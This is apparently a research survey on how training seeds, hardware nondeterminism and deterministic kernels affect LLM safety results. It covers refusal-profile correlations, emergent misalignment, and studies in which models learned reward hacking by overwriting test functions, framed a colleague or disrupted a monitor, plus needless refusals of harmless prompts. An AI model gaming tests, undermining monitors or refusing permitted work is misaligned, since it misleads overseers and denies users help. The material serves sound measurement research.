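*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on an open model, describes a system that logs each token as soon as the model generates it. When a scheduler preempts a job, the system also saves the KV cache, which holds the keys and values already computed for attention. If a hardware fault destroys the cache, the system rebuilds it by processing the logged tokens again. Without suitable batch-invariant kernels, the rebuilt cache could differ from the original in its last bits, because the engine first generated the tokens one by one but now processes many at once. The rest of the answer could then differ too.

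Continuing an interrupted answer also saves time. *RLBoost* (2025) tested a system in which three of six inference machines became unavailable at once. Moving unfinished answers to other machines, rather than restarting them, reduced the added delay by 33% when the machines dropped out 100 seconds into a step and by 76% when they dropped out at 200 seconds.

Discarding or restarting unfinished answers can bias the training data. *DeepSeek-V4* argues, without reporting a measurement, that short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption, so restarting the others makes the model more likely to write short ones. Suppose a model writes equal numbers of short and long answers, and interruptions stop 10% of the short ones and 60% of the long ones. If the unfinished answers are discarded, 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4) = 69% of the remaining answers are short. The share is the same if the program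 instead draws a new answer after every interruption until one finishes.

The effect on the model depends on how the algorithm uses the rewards. If short and long answers to a prompt earn the same reward, GRPO gives all of them an advantage of zero, so having too many short ones does not by itself push the model towards brevity. The excess of short answers could still distort updates when rewards differ. Refusals are often short, so interruptions could give them too large a share of the training data in a safety run. None of these papers tests that.

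Restarting an answer with the same seed would avoid the bias if the engine were batch-invariant and deterministic, because the model would write the same answer again. Restarting would still repeat work that a log preserves.

Some systems set long answers aside and finish them in a later step even when nothing has failed. Li and colleagues point out that a batch's contents then depend on how its answers turned out. A delayed answer may also begin with tokens generated with old weights and end with tokens generated with new ones. To repeat such a run exactly, a team would have to reproduce the timing of every delay and interruption, or replay a record of the answers that went into each batch.

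## How much do alignment results vary between seeds?

When researchers repeat a fine-tuning run with new seeds, the overall safety score usually changes by a few percentage points, but the rate of a single bad behaviour can change by 20 points or more. These figures are rough because most studies have only two to five runs per recipe. Unless the arithmetic is deterministic, the figures also include differences from rounding, which researchers can measure separately by repeating runs with the same seed.

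### Harmfulness and refusals

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's refusals, and whether the effect is the same each time. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B separately on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using versions without safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, with a different seed each time, for five epochs per run. They used LoRA, so a new seed would normally change the starting values of the added matrices as well as the data order.

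They gave every model 440 harmful requests and had another language model judge whether each answer fulfilled the request. The harmfulness score is the share of requests fulfilled. Fine-tuning always raised this score substantially, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly, the score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

The direction of the effect therefore didn't depend on the seed, but the direction of smaller differences could. Averaged over seeds, the Llama models were more harmful at a sampling temperature of 0.7 than at 0, where a model always takes the most likely token. But the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped, so a researcher with only one model could have found the opposite.

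Training probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.73 and 0.82, because the scores apparently come from answers sampled at temperature 0.7. With 440 requests and a score near 0.78, sampling one answer per request gives the score a standard deviation of up to 2 points, so the scores of five identical models could easily span 4 or 5 points. The gap is also the widest among 20 settings (four combinations at five epochs each), and the widest of many noisy gaps tends to be an overestimate.

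Results also vary between seeds in refusal training. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports training Qwen3-8B with three recipes and two seeds per recipe. Over 12 epochs, the largest gaps between seeds were 2.3 points in the rate of unsafe answers, 4.1 points in refusals of political requests, and 8.0 points in needless refusals on XSTest, which contains harmless questions that look harmful. Chang and colleagues also saw the largest change in needless refusals when they reordered their last stage.

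*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compared three seeds on one instruction dataset and found a similar contrast between behaviour and ability. Scores for cognitive biases varied somewhat more than scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Some biases nearly vanished with one seed and were much stronger with another.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. In the best-known case, GPT-4o learned to write insecure code and then expressed a willingness to harm people when answering unrelated questions.

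In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models for this effect with two seeds. For each seed, they trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, for one pass through 5,400 examples. Each copy completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times at temperature 1, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions for alignment. In the table, a positive effect means that the copy trained on insecure code was more misaligned than the one trained on secure code.

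| Model | Effect, seed 100 | Effect, seed 200 | Gap between seeds | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 3.06, significant | 4.42, significant | 1.36 | Consistent |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02, significant | 1.21, significant | 0.19 | Consistent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99, not significant | 2.06, significant | 1.07 | Seed-dependent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | 1.34, not significant | 2.29, significant | 0.95 | Seed-dependent |
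| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34, not significant | 1.00, significant | 0.66 | Seed-dependent |

The other seven models showed no significant effect with either seed. (The paper's text says six, but the table and the total of 12 imply seven.)

The last column does not measure how much the effect varies between seeds, because a significance test compares each effect with zero, not with the effect from the other seed. DeepSeek-V3.1 has the largest gap between seeds, but it counts as consistent because both of its effects are far from zero.

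The reported significance levels for Llama-3.1-70B imply a standard error of about 0.5 to 0.6 for each seed's effect, if it is the same for both seeds. The standard error of the difference between the two effects is √2 times as large, or 0.7 to 0.9. The gap of 1.07 is therefore only 1.2 to 1.5 standard errors from zero, and chance in the evaluation could easily produce it. By the same calculation, the gap for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base is less than one standard error, and the result for Qwen3-30B-Base is inconclusive. Results for these three models may still depend on the seed, but a change from "not significant" to "significant" is weak evidence that they do.

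The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early, at the last checkpoint without a significant effect. For Qwen3-235B, that was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who reused the stopping step from one run in the next could have stopped too late. Some of this difference may again come from noise around the significance threshold.

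Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) show in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* how noise can create apparent differences between runs. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss but a better alignment score. The largest gap shrank roughly as a power law as they used more evaluation data. Their runs differed in learning-rate schedule rather than seed, but noise would inflate the largest gap between seeds in the same way.

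The contrast between harmful and harmless training data looks more robust. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) plots three seeds for each of its GPT-4o fine-tunes, and reports broad misalignment after training on bad advice but not after training on good advice. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and found fine-tuned models with the same overall rate but different profiles, so two seeds with equal scores could also behave differently.

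### Reward hacking and reward models

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In the experiments reported in the blog post *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B could pass coding problems by overwriting the function that tested its code. Without an intervention, the model learned to do this in every run, usually within 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models hacked 79% of the time on average.

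Some countermeasures had less consistent results. One countermeasure penalised answers that a monitor with 90% accuracy flagged as hacking. One of the three runs still learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%. That average may not be close to the rate in any of the three runs, because training reinforces hacking once it appears in a run, and the rate otherwise stays near zero.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tested whether reward hacking leads to broader misalignment. They trained Olmo 3 models on documents describing the hacks, then ran reinforcement learning twice from the same model with different seeds. In one setting, the prompts also described the hacks. The table gives the misalignment rates for the two seeds.

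| Model and setting | Overall | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents only | 12.8% and 10.0% | 65% and 39% | 4% and 10% |
| Olmo 7B, documents and prompts | 10.1% and 14.8% | 44% and 71% | 2% and 3% |
| Olmo 32B, documents only | 6.3% and 5.7% | 25% and 15% | 9% and 15% |

The overall rates are fairly close, partly because opposite changes on different tests cancel out. On the colleague test, the 7B models differed by 26 and 27 points. The whole-number percentages suggest about 100 answers per test. If so, 4% and 10% are less than two standard errors apart, but 65% and 39% are almost four apart, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain that gap. Golechha and colleagues picked the checkpoints by hand, just after hacking peaked, so the choice of checkpoint could also account for part of the gap.

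*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a later attempt that produced reward hacking but no emergent misalignment. It used different models and a different training setup, so comparing the two results doesn't measure the effect of the seed.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) has the largest set of repeated runs. It tests consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers across rewordings or repeated samples. Africa and Mani first fine-tuned models to misbehave, then applied seven versions of this training, with five seeds for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. The standard deviation of the effect often exceeded its average, so they mainly report how many runs moved in each direction. Emergent misalignment fell in 72% of 160 runs, but sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong, fell in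 25% of 174.

These percentages combine different seeds, models and methods, so they don't measure seed variance. The significance tests also treat every run as independent, although five seeds of one model share most of their training history. The result is therefore good evidence about the models tested, but weaker evidence about how often other models would behave the same way.

Seeds can also affect alignment training through the reward model. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models shared a frozen Gemma-2B base and the same training data, with only their small output layers trained separately. The variance of the ten rewards for the same answer ranged from 3 to 14. This may overstate the practical disagreement, because reward models usually learn from the difference between two answers' rewards. One model could give every answer 3 points more than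 another and still rank them the same way.

None of these studies separately reports how much results for deception vary between seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein's prompts include deception, but they pool it with seven other categories when they compare seeds. Africa and Mani did not test deceptive alignment.

### Separating evaluation noise from training variance

A measured score combines a property of the trained model with the luck of the evaluation. For one evaluation of one model, write

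Y = μ + T + E

where μ is the average score over all possible runs of the recipe, T is this model's true departure from that average, and E is the evaluation noise. If T and E are independent and each model's score is the average of m evaluations, then

variance between measured scores = Var(T) + Var(E)/m

Researchers can estimate Var(E) by evaluating the same model several times, and then subtract its share. Suppose five models get four evaluations each. The scores of a single model have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the five averages have a standard deviation of 3. The training variance is then about 9 − 4/4 = 8, a standard deviation of 2.8 points. With only one evaluation per model, the measured standard deviation would be about √(8 + 4) = 3.5, and nobody could tell how much of it came from training. (Jordan's correction, the basis of the argument that seed variance is harmless,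 also removes the luck of which prompts are on the test.)

Evaluation noise can account for most of an apparent seed effect. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines labels for how difficult each problem is for a model, based on 32 sampled answers per problem. Labels from models trained with different seeds had a disagreement score of 0.249. Labels from repeated sampling of one fixed model had a score of 0.202, or 81% as high. With 128 answers per problem, the scores fell to 0.166 across seeds and 0.123 for the fixed model, which is still 74% as high.

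Pass-or-fail verdicts are especially unstable, because a tiny change can push a score across the threshold. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) shows this with small reinforcement learning agents in a grid world. Evaluation noise made up 16% of the variance between seeds in the final scores of one type of agent, but 76% of the variance in the verdict on whether an agent had learned the task. Re-evaluating the same saved agents on newly sampled episodes changed the verdict for 8 of 30 runs.

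Averaging more answers per question reduces sampling noise. Each set of the mathematics competition AIME used here has only 30 questions, so a single answer changes a single-pass score by 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 evaluation seeds on small tests like this. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) averages 32 answers per question and reports standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points on AIME. It also reports a variation of 0.3 points between three training runs, which is too small for a single evaluation to detect even with 32 answers per question.

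Some safety papers report only the variation that comes from evaluation. *SHARD* (2026) tests the stability of a safety method by sampling five answers to each of 50 prompts from a fixed trained model, and acknowledges that this is no substitute for retraining. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) also varies the sampling seed rather than the training seed. Refusal decisions flipped at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. These rates measure how predictable a single trained model is and don't show how much a second training run would differ.

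Judge errors behave differently from sampling noise. Suppose a judge wrongly flags a share a of the safe answers and misses a share b of the harmful ones. Then

measured rate = a + (1 − a − b) × true rate

If the judge's false positive and false negative rates are both 10%, a true gap of 10 points between two seeds is measured as 8. Consistent errors like these shrink the measured spread, and repeating the judging doesn't expose them. Schreiber and Goldstein's judge gave the same score 94% of the time when it scored a completion again, but its agreement with a second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was only moderate. Judge errors could also create a gap where none exists, if one seed writes in a style that the judge misreads more often.

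Scores fluctuate during training, so the choice of checkpoint also adds noise. To measure seed noise, *Signal and Noise* (2025) averages each run's last few checkpoints before computing the standard deviation between runs. The same averaging would be a useful check on results that depend on one checkpoint per run, such as those of Golechha and colleagues.

### Why some capability scores vary so little

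Large seed effects also occur outside safety tests. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen mixture-of-experts model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They ran one configuration three times with different seeds, which controlled only the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the data order. The models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Answers were not sampled, so the 7.7-point range comes from training. This range was larger than every data or recipe effect they had measured in single runs, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

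Reinforcement learning studies have found much smaller spreads. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write code, with three seeds for each of three reward rules. The standard deviation of the pass rate was at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. *WinDOM* (Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to click on the right part of a screen. Three seeds gave ranges of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 points on three tests. All three runs started from the same supervised checkpoint, and repeated evaluations of one model on different GPUs gave identical scores.

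Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs give an estimated standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Even the lower end is well above the values in the coding study, so the difference between the studies probably isn't due to chance alone.

Test size is not a good explanation. Li Chen and colleagues' smallest range came from their smallest test (510 items), while the Greek test has 1,000. Training length doesn't fit either, since Zheng and colleagues compared the 32-billion-parameter coding runs after 6,000 steps, while the Greek runs lasted fewer than 2,000. The coding runs used a very low learning rate, which may have kept them close together.

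The scoring rule explains much of the Greek result. The overall score averages mathematics, common sense and logic, and the low-scoring run scored 20.6 points lower on logic than the first run. If the three parts count equally, that drop accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points between the two runs' overall scores. The logic score is also an average, taken over three possible answers (true, false and unknown). Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe a seed change that cut the share of true statements recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model had started answering "unknown" instead. A change in how often a model answers "unknown" can therefore look like a general loss of ability. The low-scoring run also left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

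Variation between seeds may also depend on what the training rewards. In both reinforcement learning studies, the reward closely matches the test, since code has to pass and clicks have to land in the right place. The reward doesn't specify how a program should fail, and the type of failure varied more. In the coding runs with the strictest reward, the pass rate had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, while the share of hard problems on which the program was wrong rather than too slow had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. The smaller number of hard problems may account for some of that difference.

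D'Amour and colleagues' work on underspecification predicts that seeds will matter most for behaviour that the training leaves open. The Greek runs partly fit this prediction. Their training data was mostly Greek, and all three models reasoned in Greek almost all the time, in traces of similar length. In contrast, Fraser and colleagues' harmless fine-tuning data left safety behaviour open, because it contained nothing about which requests to refuse. Nobody has tested the prediction directly by comparing rewarded and unrewarded behaviour in the same set of runs.

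These comparisons all work poorly for rare behaviours. The spread of a rate near zero looks small in percentage points, but a change from 1% to 2% doubles the number of bad answers. With 100 answers per model, the standard error of that difference is 1.7 points, so the test could not distinguish a seed that doubled the rate from one that had no effect.

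## How much does hardware nondeterminism alone change a model's refusals?

Hardware nondeterminism changed refusals only slightly when Chang and colleagues repeated fine-tuning with the same seed. But when they repeated pretraining with the same seed and then applied the same safety training, the set of prompts the models refused changed almost as much as with a new seed.

### Comparing refusals prompt by prompt

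The main experiment covers 150 models with a billion parameters each. The 75 base models come from DataDecide, a collection that the research institute Ai2 pretrained on 25 datasets, with three seeds per dataset. The pretraining seed determines both the starting weights and the data order. Chang and colleagues gave each base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. The training consisted of SFT, in which about one example in eight was safety data, and then DPO on about 378,000 pairs.

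Two models can have the same refusal rate and still refuse different prompts. To detect such differences, the researchers sampled 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the share of answers that WildGuard, a classifier, did not label as refusals. These shares make up a model's refusal profile. They then correlated the profiles of each pair of models.

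With only 20 answers per prompt, even two identical models would have slightly different profiles. The researchers therefore split each model's answers into two halves and correlated the two resulting profiles. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the full profile is

ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

and the corrected correlation between models a and b is

corrected r = r / √(ρₐ × ρ_b)

For example, h = 0.90 gives a reliability of 0.947. If two models with that reliability have a measured correlation of 0.947, the corrected correlation is 1, and sampling noise can explain the whole difference between their profiles. Correlation doesn't detect uniform shifts, though. If one model refused every prompt 5 percentage points more often than another, their correlation would still be 1, so their overall refusal rates need to be compared too.

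The table gives average corrected correlations. The average for different pretraining datasets covers all 25 datasets, and the others come from models pretrained on a single dataset.

| What differs between the two models | Correlation of refusal profiles |
|---|---|
| Sharding during SFT, and rounding | 0.9999 |
| Order of the fine-tuning examples | 0.985 |
| Pretraining run, with the same seed | 0.844 |
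| Pretraining run, with different seeds | 0.814 |
| Pretraining run and dataset | 0.779 |
| Safety examples in SFT, with the same pretraining run | 0.558 |

A model's pretraining run affects which prompts it refuses much more than its pretraining dataset does. When a model answered a jailbreak prompt at least nine times in ten, a second model fine-tuned from the same base in a different data order also did so in 75% of cases. The figure was 61% when the second model came from a different pretraining run on the same dataset. The dataset has more effect on how often a model refuses. It accounted for 49% of the variance between models, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the fine-tuning seed. These shares are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the dataset's share runs from 12% to 70%.

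Replacing the safety examples changed the profiles more than anything else in the table. It also cut the share of jailbreak prompts that the models answered from 49% to 25%. Not knowing exactly which safety data a run used is therefore a bigger problem than rounding differences.

### Repeating fine-tuning with the same seed

For one base model, Chang and colleagues ran all of safety training twice with the same seed and sharding, without determinism settings. The losses in such pairs of runs diverge at the third step, but the Euclidean distance between the final weights was only 6.4. Changing the order of the examples gave a distance of 34.3, so nondeterminism moved the weights about a fifth as far.

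The researchers also retrained twelve models with a different sharding setting in the SFT stage. The two versions of each model ended 9.0 apart on average, about a quarter of the distance for a new seed. Their refusal rates on seven prompt sets differed by at most 2.2 points, and their profiles had a correlation of 0.9999 (95% interval 0.9988 to 1.0012). Ordinary nondeterminism also affects these pairs, so it probably leaves the profile almost unchanged too.

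It is less clear whether the new sharding setting had an effect of its own. The pairs were 1.4 times as far apart as the identical repeat, but there was only one repeat. The ratio also ranged from about 1.2 for one base model to 1.6 for another, so base models may differ in how much they amplify noise. With the new setting, the models refused slightly less on every prompt set, by an average of 0.1 to 0.4 points.

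The researchers rejected another sharding setting after a 50-step test because its loss differed from that of the reference runs by up to 1.22, and their check allowed only 0.81. They later noticed that its loss was higher than in the reference runs on 44 of 48 steps. This may be partly due to chance, since they had only two reference runs. Still, a change in how GPUs divide the work is worth testing even if it should affect only rounding.

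For OLMo 2 1B, they repeated only the DPO stage, once with the same seed and twice with new seeds. The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that were refusals.

| Prompt set | Original | Same seed again | New seed | Another new seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, without jailbreaks | 64.6 | 65.0 | 61.6 | 62.8 |
| HarmBench, jailbreaks | 55.6 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 50.9 |
| OR-Bench (harmless but suspicious-looking) | 37.3 | 36.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
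| SORRY-Bench | 71.6 | 71.1 | 67.4 | 70.1 |
| StrongREJECT | 91.2 | 90.9 | 88.3 | 89.9 |
| WildJailbreak | 52.9 | 52.8 | 46.6 | 48.1 |
| XSTest (harmful and harmless) | 40.5 | 40.3 | 38.2 | 37.2 |

The same-seed repeat had refusal rates within 1.6 points of the original run's on all seven sets, while the two runs with new seeds had rates 1.3 to 7.6 points lower than the original's. The new-seed runs differed from each other by at most 2.7 points, so the original data order seems to be the unusual one. If nondeterminism had caused the original's high rates, the repeat's rates would probably have been lower, closer to those of the new seeds. This is good evidence that the data order caused the high rates, although it comes from four runs.

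Distance in weights predicted behaviour poorly here. The same-seed repeat ended 1.67 from the original, more than half the distance of about 3.05 for a new seed. But the repeat's refusal profile had a corrected correlation of 0.997 with the original's, compared with 0.981 to 0.989 for new seeds.

### Repeating pretraining with the same seed

Chang and colleagues also pretrained one DataDecide model twice more with its original seed. They confirmed that the starting weights matched the released ones exactly. They then checked their reconstruction of the data order using a smaller released model with the same seed. A language model has a lower loss on batches it has just trained on, and this model's loss was clearly lower on the batches it should have seen most recently if the reconstruction was correct.

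In a separate short test, three runs with the same seed had different weights after one step. The difference was 0.00025% of the size of the weights, and it grew to about 2% by step 100. The difference was similar whether two runs used the same machine or different machines with the same type of GPU. The printed loss, rounded to four digits, first differed between steps 7 and 26, so training logs can match even after the models have diverged.

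By the end of pretraining, the reruns were about 94% as far from the original as a run with a different seed would be. If two sets of weights have the same length and c is the cosine of the angle between them, their distance relative to that length is

√(2 − 2c)

Unrelated weights have a cosine near zero and are about 1.41 apart. Runs with different seeds ended 1.42 apart. The first rerun ended 1.34 from the original, with a cosine of 0.11, so the two were only slightly similar despite sharing a seed.

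Each rerun took about four days and ran in two-day segments, so it had to resume from a checkpoint. A faulty resume can't be the main reason for the difference, because after 2,500 of 69,369 steps, a few hours into the first segment, the first rerun was already 86% as far from the original as a run with a different seed.

Ordinary quality measures hardly changed. The two reruns averaged 58.1% and 57.8% on ten benchmarks, compared with 57.9% for the three released models for that dataset. The researchers also reran a smaller model, with 150 million parameters, using the same seed. They had predicted that its perplexity would stay within 1% of the original's throughout training, but the largest difference was 4.7%. Another same-seed rerun differed from their first rerun by at least as much, which suggests that the 1% limit was unrealistic.

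After the same safety training, models from the three same-seed runs had refusal profiles that correlated at 0.844. The correlation was 0.814 for different seeds and 0.985 for models from a single pretraining run. The two reruns used the same type of hardware and software, which differed from the original run's setup, but the change in setup had no detectable effect.

The small advantage from sharing a seed (0.030) is uncertain. Its 95% interval (0.021 to 0.040) accounts for uncertainty from the choice of prompts, but not from the small number of pretraining runs. With another classifier as the judge, the advantage was 0.018, and on harmless prompts models with the same seed were less alike than models with different seeds.

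A seed fixes both the starting weights and the data order, so the researchers also pretrained two models that each shared only one of these with a given released model. Pairs with the same starting weights and pairs with the same data order both correlated at 0.822, and pairs with neither in common correlated at 0.823. Correlations for single pairs of base models ranged from 0.79 to 0.85, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

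### Why fine-tuning amplifies noise less

Training length doesn't explain the contrast. After about 16,500 updates of safety training, models with the same seed were about a fifth as far apart as models with different seeds. In pretraining, same-seed runs were 86% as far apart as different-seed runs after only 2,500 updates.

The starting point is a better explanation. Pretraining starts from random weights, and Kwok and colleagues found that small perturbations affect image classifiers most at that point. Two fine-tuning runs start from the same trained model, and safety training moves its weights relatively little. But pretraining and fine-tuning also differ in learning rate and data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the starting point.

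Measurements of the models' internal activity support the idea that fine-tuning builds on what the base model already contains. Chang and colleagues estimated each model's refusal direction, the average difference between its internal activity on harmful and harmless instructions. These directions had an average cosine of 0.947 between models that shared a base model, but were nearly unrelated between models from different pretraining runs, with an average of −0.021. They therefore compared how strongly each prompt activated a model along its own direction.

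They then set this activation in one model, prompt by prompt, to the standardized value from a model with a different pretraining run. This made the first model's refusal profile more like the second's. The correlation between them rose about halfway from the level typical of models with different pretraining runs to the level typical of models that share one. When they assigned the values to the wrong prompts, the profiles moved further apart. The refusal direction therefore accounts for some of the difference in refusals between pretraining runs, at least in these models.

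Repeating fine-tuning from one base model shows how stable fine-tuning is, but not which prompts a model from a different pretraining run would refuse after the same safety training.

### The wrong starting checkpoint

Before the main experiment, Chang and colleagues tested their pipeline by trying to reproduce Ai2's own fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B. They started from the base weights that the model card names. The refusal rates looked right, within 3 points of Ai2's on all seven prompt sets. But across harmful prompts, the refusal profile correlated with Ai2's at only 0.811, compared with 0.933 between two of their own models with different seeds. (The correlations in this comparison are not corrected for sampling noise.)

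The researchers found the cause by comparing the weights. After SFT, the distance between their model's weights and Ai2's was 4,955, while changing the seed moved their own model by only 42.6. Ai2 had started from an intermediate checkpoint from the second stage of pretraining, stored on another branch of the same repository. When the researchers started from that checkpoint, the distance fell to 15.6 and the correlation after DPO rose to 0.949. The choice of checkpoint mattered far more than any numerical noise they measured in fine-tuning.

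With the right checkpoint, however, the refusal rates no longer passed the test. On WildJailbreak, the model's refusal rate was 5.2 points lower than that of Ai2's model. A test based only on average refusal rates would have accepted the wrong starting model and rejected the right one.

To find the source of this gap, the researchers ran DPO on Ai2's SFT model with Ai2's seed. The resulting model's refusal rates were within 1.0 points of those of Ai2's final model on every set, so most of the gap came from the difference between the two SFT models. Those models' refusal rates differed by at most 0.8 points on any set after SFT, but by 4.2 points on WildJailbreak after DPO with the same seed.

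Chang and colleagues cite a similar result from *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026). That study compared branches of one pretraining run that differed only in their final data. The branches refused similarly after SFT but differently after further identical post-training, so differences that look harmless after one stage can grow in the next. The 1.6-point limit came from repeating DPO on one cluster, so it may understate the variation when another team repeats the whole pipeline on its own machines, perhaps with different software versions.

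The researchers had committed to stop if this reproduction failed. They began the main experiment before finding the cause of the gap, but it turned out to be within the range of results across their own DPO seeds, and every model they compared went through the same pipeline.

### Limits of the evidence

WildGuard missed many refusals, and almost all its errors were of this kind. In a weighted sample of the 150 models' answers to jailbreaks, it classed 54.9% as non-refusals, while two of the researchers classed only 29.7% that way. At WildGuard's error rates, a true difference of 1 point between two models would be measured as about 0.6 points. If the same error rates apply to OLMo 2, the largest difference between the identical DPO runs, 1.6 points, would correspond to a true difference of about 2.6 points.

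Judge errors could also make related models look more similar than they are, because such models often write nearly the same answer and the judge would repeat its mistake. To check for this, the two researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. With their labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.635 for models with the same base and 0.479 for models with different pretraining seeds. With WildGuard's labels for the same answers, the correlations were 0.773 and 0.570. Models with the same base were more strongly correlated with both sets of labels, but the sample didn't include any same-seed reruns.

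There are also few exact repeats: one pair for all of safety training, one pair for DPO alone, and two pretraining reruns of a single model. The twelve sharding pairs make the fine-tuning result more convincing, but all twelve come from base models pretrained on the same dataset.

No model had more than a billion parameters. The safety training stopped before the two reinforcement learning stages in OLMo 2's recipe, so these experiments don't measure how much refusals would vary between same-seed reinforcement learning runs. The close agreement between repeated SFT and DPO runs may not carry over, because in reinforcement learning a rounding difference can change the text a model trains on.

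### Other fixed-seed reruns

Summers and Dinneen trained a small recurrent language model from random weights, and their finding is consistent with the pretraining result. Two runs differed on 17.4% of predictions when all sources of variation were present, and on about as many when only one source was present.

Fine-tuning results are less consistent. In *AQLoRA*, Islam (2026) fine-tuned a language model on common-sense questions with quantized LoRA, which keeps most of the frozen weights in a 4-bit format to save memory. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.24 points across three runs with the same seed, nearly the same as the 0.25 points across six runs with different seeds. This seems to contradict Chang and colleagues' experiments, where same-seed runs agreed much more closely.

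Three runs are too few to settle the question, because the 95% interval for their standard deviation spans about 0.12 to 1.5 points. Islam also used a learning rate of 0.0003, ten times the rate in Chang and colleagues' SFT stage, and trained newly added matrices instead of the original weights. Either difference could make a run more sensitive to rounding. Average accuracy is also a coarse measure, and even a new seed barely changed it here.

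Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, fine-tuned models with 400 million parameters to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Repeated runs with the same seed were bit-identical only in deterministic mode, and training in that mode followed a different path from the ordinary runs. Deterministic kernels may add numbers in a different order, so a deterministic run is another sample from the same recipe, not the result that ordinary runs would give without noise.

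## What does bitwise repeatability take, and what does it cost?

On one type of machine, most of the slowdown from repeatable training comes from the backward pass of attention, where a fixed order of addition makes parts of the GPU wait for each other. Getting the same bits on different hardware takes much more work, because developers have to replace nearly every kernel.

### Why a fixed order stalls the GPU

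In FlashAttention 3's deterministic mode, each multiprocessor handles its own block of keys, and the multiprocessors take turns adding to the query gradients. If they all start with the same queries, they finish computing at the same time, but the second has to wait for the first to add its part, the third for the second, and so on.

The problem is worse for language models because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose a text has four blocks of keys and four of queries. The first key block interacts with all four query blocks, but the last interacts only with the fourth. The multiprocessor with the last key block therefore has only one calculation to do, finishes it early, and waits for the first multiprocessor to work through query blocks 1 to 3 and reach block 4.

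Qiang and colleagues model this delay in *DASH*. Let n be the number of blocks (and of multiprocessors), c the time to compute one task, and r the time to add its result. A layer runs several attention calculations side by side, called heads. Apart from a delay at the start, each head takes

default deterministic order: n(c + r)

evenly shared work: ½(n + 1)(c + r)

With four blocks, the default order takes 4(c + r), although the work could be done in 2.5(c + r). With many blocks, the default order takes almost twice as long as necessary.

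DASH reorders the tasks. One of its methods processes the query blocks in reverse, so all multiprocessors start with the last query block, which interacts with every key block. A multiprocessor with only one task therefore finishes quickly and moves on to the next head.

Another method ensures that no two multiprocessors work on the same queries at the same time. For attention that isn't limited to earlier tokens, as in many image models, three multiprocessors would follow this schedule:

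| | First task | Second task | Third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiprocessor 1 | Query block 1 | Query block 2 | Query block 3 |
| Multiprocessor 2 | Query block 2 | Query block 3 | Query block 1 |
| Multiprocessor 3 | Query block 3 | Query block 1 | Query block 2 |

Query block 1 gets its contributions from multiprocessors 1, 3 and 2, in that order, on every run. The order has to stay the same, but it doesn't have to be ascending. A variant for language models also pairs the key blocks that have the most work with those that have the least.

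On NVIDIA H800 GPUs, FlashAttention 3's deterministic mode reduced the throughput of the attention backward pass by up to 37.9%. DASH made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. Even if both maximums came from the same setting, DASH's throughput would still be about 20% below that of the nondeterministic version.

The gain is smaller than the model predicts, partly because the model leaves out the time multiprocessors take to signal each other, from about 200 to more than 500 clock cycles. In one test without causal masking, on texts of 16,384 tokens, DASH was slightly slower than the original. The balanced schedule for language models also needs about ten more registers per thread. With large attention heads, the registers run out, and simply reversing the order is faster.

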